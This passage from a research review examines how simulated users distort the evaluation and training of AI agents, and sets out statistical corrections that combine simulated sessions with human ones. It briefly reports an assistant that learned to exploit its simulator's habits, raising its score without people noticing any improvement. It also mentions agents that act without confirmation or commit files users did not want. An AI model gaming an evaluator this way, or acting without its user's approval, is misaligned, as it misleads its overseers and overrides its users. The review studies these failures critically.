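One of the real users was a gamer who wanted a program that would draw an aiming mark over a shooting game. The gamer didn't want to edit any files and described problems by their symptoms, such as "yea dude its just like not updating". So the profile described a non-technical person with no coding background.

Terra, playing this gamer, told the agent that it was calling a property as if it were a function and specified which file to correct first. Ten messages later, Terra was writing out lines of code. The simulator could do this because it received the contents of the agent's files on every turn and had the technical knowledge to understand them. Across the 351 sessions, Terra's messages contained code about three and a half times as often as real users' messages did.

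Such a user makes the agent look better than it is. An agent that can't find its own bug fails with the real gamer but may succeed with the simulated one, and the session then doesn't show the weakness. People who compared faulty and normal replays spotted this behaviour no better than chance, so reading a few sessions is not a sufficient check.

Profiles can introduce errors too. In a session about a voice assistant, the original agent chose two speech models, and the profile listed them as the user's requirements. If a new agent chose different but equally good models, the simulated user could make complaints that the real user would never have made.

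### Training an assistant against the simulator

Suh and colleagues trained copies of the same small model as assistants, changing only the simulated user each one practiced with. Language models scored the practice conversations, and the assistants learned to get higher scores. People preferred the trained assistant to the original model when its simulated user had been trained on real users' messages, like the UserLM of Naous and colleagues. They showed no such preference when the simulated user was a language model playing the role of a user.

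Participants chose a writing task, such as a blog post about learning a language, and worked on it for at least five turns with two assistants side by side. In direct comparisons between the two trained assistants, the one trained with the more realistic simulated user won 57.3% of the time.

In training, however, the role-play-trained assistant's score with its own practice partner had risen from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. A team that looked only at this score would have reported a large improvement that people could not detect.

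Testing with a different simulator would have given some warning. With the simulator trained on real messages, the role-play-trained assistant scored 72.9 and the other assistant scored 82.5. With the role-playing simulator, their scores were nearly equal. The gap also grew as the conversation went on, but only with the more realistic simulator. Testing with a second simulator is therefore an easy first check on any improvement a team has made using the first.

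This is the most direct evidence that a simulator's quality matters to people, but the study used small assistants, short conversations and only writing tasks, and it did not include agents that use tools. Training is also a harsher test of a simulator than evaluation, because an assistant can learn to exploit the simulator's habits during training but not during evaluation.

### Reproducing real successes and failures

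Kantharuban and Mueller ask whether a simulated customer succeeds and fails where the real one did. Their method, CUE, converts a recorded session into a list of 1,024 numbers, and a small language model turns them into instructions about behaviour and style. The instructions go into the prompt of whichever model plays the user, along with eight examples from other people's conversations. CUE was trained on about 170,000 conversations, partly by comparing what people wrote with what language models would have written at the same point.

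The test used 483 of the human sessions that Zhou, Sun and colleagues collected, in which a GPT-5.2 agent succeeded 61% of the time. For each session, a simulated version of the participant attempted the same task with the same agent. PPol and RealUserSim are two other methods of writing personas.

| Agent's success rate, by model playing the customer | No persona | CUE | PPol | RealUserSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
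| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 26% | 16% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 70% | 70% | 39% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 40% | 73% | 27% | 29% |

Adding a persona often made the success rate less accurate. With Gemini, PPol's customers looked the most human by an automatic measure of behaviour, although PPol had an advantage there because it was tuned on the same features. But they were to blame for 88% of their failed sessions, compared with 21% for the real participants. A simulated customer can evidently sound like a person and be much worse at the errand. (Seshadri and colleagues blamed human customers far more often, but their study did not filter out careless participants in the same way.)

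CUE, with Gemini as the customer, did best at matching individual outcomes. It scored 0.62 on macro-F1, which averages how well a method identifies successes and failures. Random guesses with the same overall success rate would score about 0.49. By a rough calculation, 0.62 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.26 between the human and simulated outcomes. Even this may overstate how well CUE predicts outcomes, because it sees the whole human session beforehand, and its designers say they can't guarantee that no information about the outcome gets through.

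Kantharuban and Mueller used only one agent in this test, so they can't say whether better-matched outcomes lead to better rankings. They sensibly recommend replaying observed sessions before relying on a simulator for anything larger.

### Predicting the ratings users didn't give

An imperfect prediction can still be useful if some real results are available to correct it. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues used this approach, in a method they call PULSE, to fill in the missing ratings in their study of coding agents. They applied it to the OpenHands web platform, which prompted users for a rating of one to five stars whenever the agent finished a piece of work. The platform collected ratings for 1,747 sessions, with an average of 4.07.

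The model that predicts the other ratings uses 15 features of a session, such as the user's mood and whether the agent pushed code to the project. The estimated average rating for one version of the agent is

estimate = Ȳ + λ(f̄_unrated − f̄_rated)

where Ȳ is the average of the real ratings, f̄_rated and f̄_unrated are the average predictions for sessions with and without ratings, and λ is a weight. Suppose the real ratings average 4.1 stars, and the model predicts 4.2 for those sessions and 4.0 for the rest. The rated sessions were apparently a slightly lucky sample, so with a weight of 0.5 the estimate falls to 4.0. A model that is always too generous does no harm, because its error appears in both averages and cancels.

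The results differed from benchmarks most clearly on writing programs from scratch. GPT-5 scored 19 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4 on a benchmark for this, but users rated it 17.9% lower. On fixing automated builds, GPT-5 did much better on both the benchmark and user ratings. Sessions with GPT-5 had 32% fewer user messages and 16% fewer code pushes, which the researchers interpret as users giving up early.

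However, some of these comparisons use as few as 35 ratings, so a difference of ten points could easily be due to chance. Across the seven kinds of task, the correlation between benchmark differences and user ratings was slightly negative for these two models (−0.18 in one place in the paper and −0.11 in another). With only seven data points, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.7. Users' overall preference for Claude Sonnet 4 is better supported than the claim that benchmarks and user ratings are negatively correlated.

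The reported gain in precision is also doubtful. With plenty of unrated sessions, the best possible weight multiplies the width of a confidence interval by √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between predicted and real ratings. The best model's correlation was 0.29, which would make intervals about 4% narrower. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues report intervals 39.5% narrower, which would need a correlation of about 0.8. They say that the gain varies with how well the model fits each comparison, but the fit would have to vary a great deal to explain this difference. Training the model on the same ratings later used to correct it could produce such a result by mistake.

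In the comparison of Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newer model's estimated advantage is between −4% and 12% using real ratings alone. The narrower interval, from 2% to 8%, excludes zero.

### Correcting a simulated success rate

PULSE predicts ratings of real sessions, but the same reasoning works when the prediction is the result of a simulated session. Suppose a researcher runs a simulated user on many tasks and has people do a random few of the same tasks. The simplest correction is

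corrected rate = S̄_all + (H̄ − S̄)

where S̄_all is the simulated success rate over all the tasks, and H̄ and S̄ are the human and simulated success rates on the few that people did. The term in brackets is the average human-minus-simulated difference.

For example, simulated users succeed on 78% of 2,000 tasks. On 100 of these tasks, people succeed 64 times and simulated users 80 times. Subtracting this 16-point gap from 78% gives a corrected rate of 62%. This is two points below the 64% human rate because simulated users succeed slightly more often on those 100 tasks than on the rest.

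On average the correction gives the right answer, however biased the simulator is. But it isn't always more precise than ignoring the simulator. Let σ_H and σ_S be the standard deviations of single human and simulated outcomes, ρ the correlation between them on the same task, and n the number of tasks that people did. If there are so many simulated tasks that S̄_all is practically exact, the variances are

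human sessions alone: σ_H² / n

corrected rate: (σ_H² + σ_S² − 2ρσ_Hσ_S) / n

The second is smaller only if 2ρσ_Hσ_S is greater than σ_S², which means

ρ > σ_S / (2σ_H)

For an outcome that is either success or failure, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. With success rates of 64% for people and 78% for simulated users, σ_H is 0.48 and σ_S is about 0.414, so the correlation has to exceed about 0.43. Below that, the noise from the simulated sessions outweighs the benefit of the extra tasks. CUE's best simulator has a correlation of about 0.26, which would be too low.

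A weight on the simulated part removes this problem:

weighted rate = H̄ + λ(S̄_all − S̄)

With λ = 1 this is the simple correction, and with λ = 0 it is the human result alone. The variance is now (σ_H² − 2λρσ_Hσ_S + λ²σ_S²) / n, which is smallest when λ = ρσ_H / σ_S. Putting that weight back in gives

σ_H²(1 − ρ²) / n

This can't be larger than the variance of the human sessions alone. If the simulator is useless, ρ and the weight are both 0, and the researcher loses only the cost of the simulation.

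| Correlation | Human sessions alone | Simple correction | Weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| 0.26 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| 0.43 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| 0.60 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 3.8 |

The figures are standard errors in percentage points for 100 human sessions. At a correlation of 0.26, the best weight is about 0.3, and the estimate in the example becomes 64 + 0.3 × (78 − 80) = 63.4%. The guarantee assumes the researcher knows the best weight. In practice, the researcher estimates it from the same 100 tasks, so a small study can get it wrong and lose a little precision. Setting the weight from earlier data avoids this.

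At a correlation of 0.26, the gain is modest: 100 human sessions become as informative as about 107. Seven more human sessions at $50 each would cost $350, and 2,000 simulated ones at 14.5 cents each would cost $290, so simulation would save only $60. With success rates of 64% and 78%, some outcomes have to differ, so the correlation can't exceed about 0.71. Even at that limit, 100 human sessions would be only as informative as about 200. Running the simulator several times on each task and averaging the results can raise the correlation, because the result of a single run depends partly on chance.

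The correction also depends on which tasks and people the researcher chooses. If people do only the easier tasks, the estimate will be too high. The estimate will apply to role-players rather than real customers if participants are paid to play customers. A correction measured with one agent may also be wrong for another, because simulated users have been found to favour one agent. A comparison of two agents therefore needs human sessions with both.

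### What the correction cannot find

The formula also works for the rate of a particular failure, provided someone has recorded whether it happened in each session. If the failure never occurs in either the human or the simulated sessions, every term in the formula is zero, so the estimate is zero whatever the weight. The usual standard error is also zero, which makes it look certain that the failure never happens. The researcher can conclude only that its rate with people is probably below about 3/n, and extra simulated sessions don't lower that limit.

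If the failure occurs only with people, the simulated terms are zero, so the formula returns the human rate unchanged.

A failure that nobody has thought to record is worse, because researchers can miss it even when their success rate is accurate. On τ-bench, for example, a researcher could estimate an agent's success rate to within one percentage point and still not know that the agent habitually acts without confirmation.

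### Observe people, simulate variations, confirm with people

The most workable order is therefore to study people first. Suppose a team wants to improve a coding agent. Working without a prepared list of failures, it watches 40 developers, each in one session on their own project, and writes down whatever goes wrong. A failure that affects 7% of sessions has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Say that in six of the sessions (15%), the agent commits files the developer didn't want to include.

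Next the team replays those sessions with the same agent and a simulated version of each developer. If the unwanted commits don't recur, or the simulated developers prevent them by giving advice the real ones never gave, the simulator isn't useful for studying this problem. The team can also deliberately add faults, such as a simulated developer who approves everything, to check that its measures detect them.

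A simulator that passes is good for trying variations. The team might write four new sets of instructions for the agent and test each one with simulated developers who are vague, hurried or mistaken about what they have changed, keeping everything else the same. With real developers, this would be slow and expensive. Detecting a drop in unwanted commits from 15% to 5% with 80% power takes about 140 sessions per version, so testing the original and the four alternatives would take about 700.

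If simulation narrows the four to the best two, the team needs about 420 sessions to compare them with the original. Keeping two is safer than keeping one because even the best simulator in the comparison by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues ranked about one in six pairs of agents in the wrong order.

The confirming sessions should involve new developers, because the team has already used the first 40 developers' sessions to choose the problem and build the simulator. Each new developer should be randomly assigned to a version of the agent. Someone should also read the new sessions for failures that weren't on the original list. For example, an agent that now asks before every commit may annoy people, even if no simulated developer complained about it.
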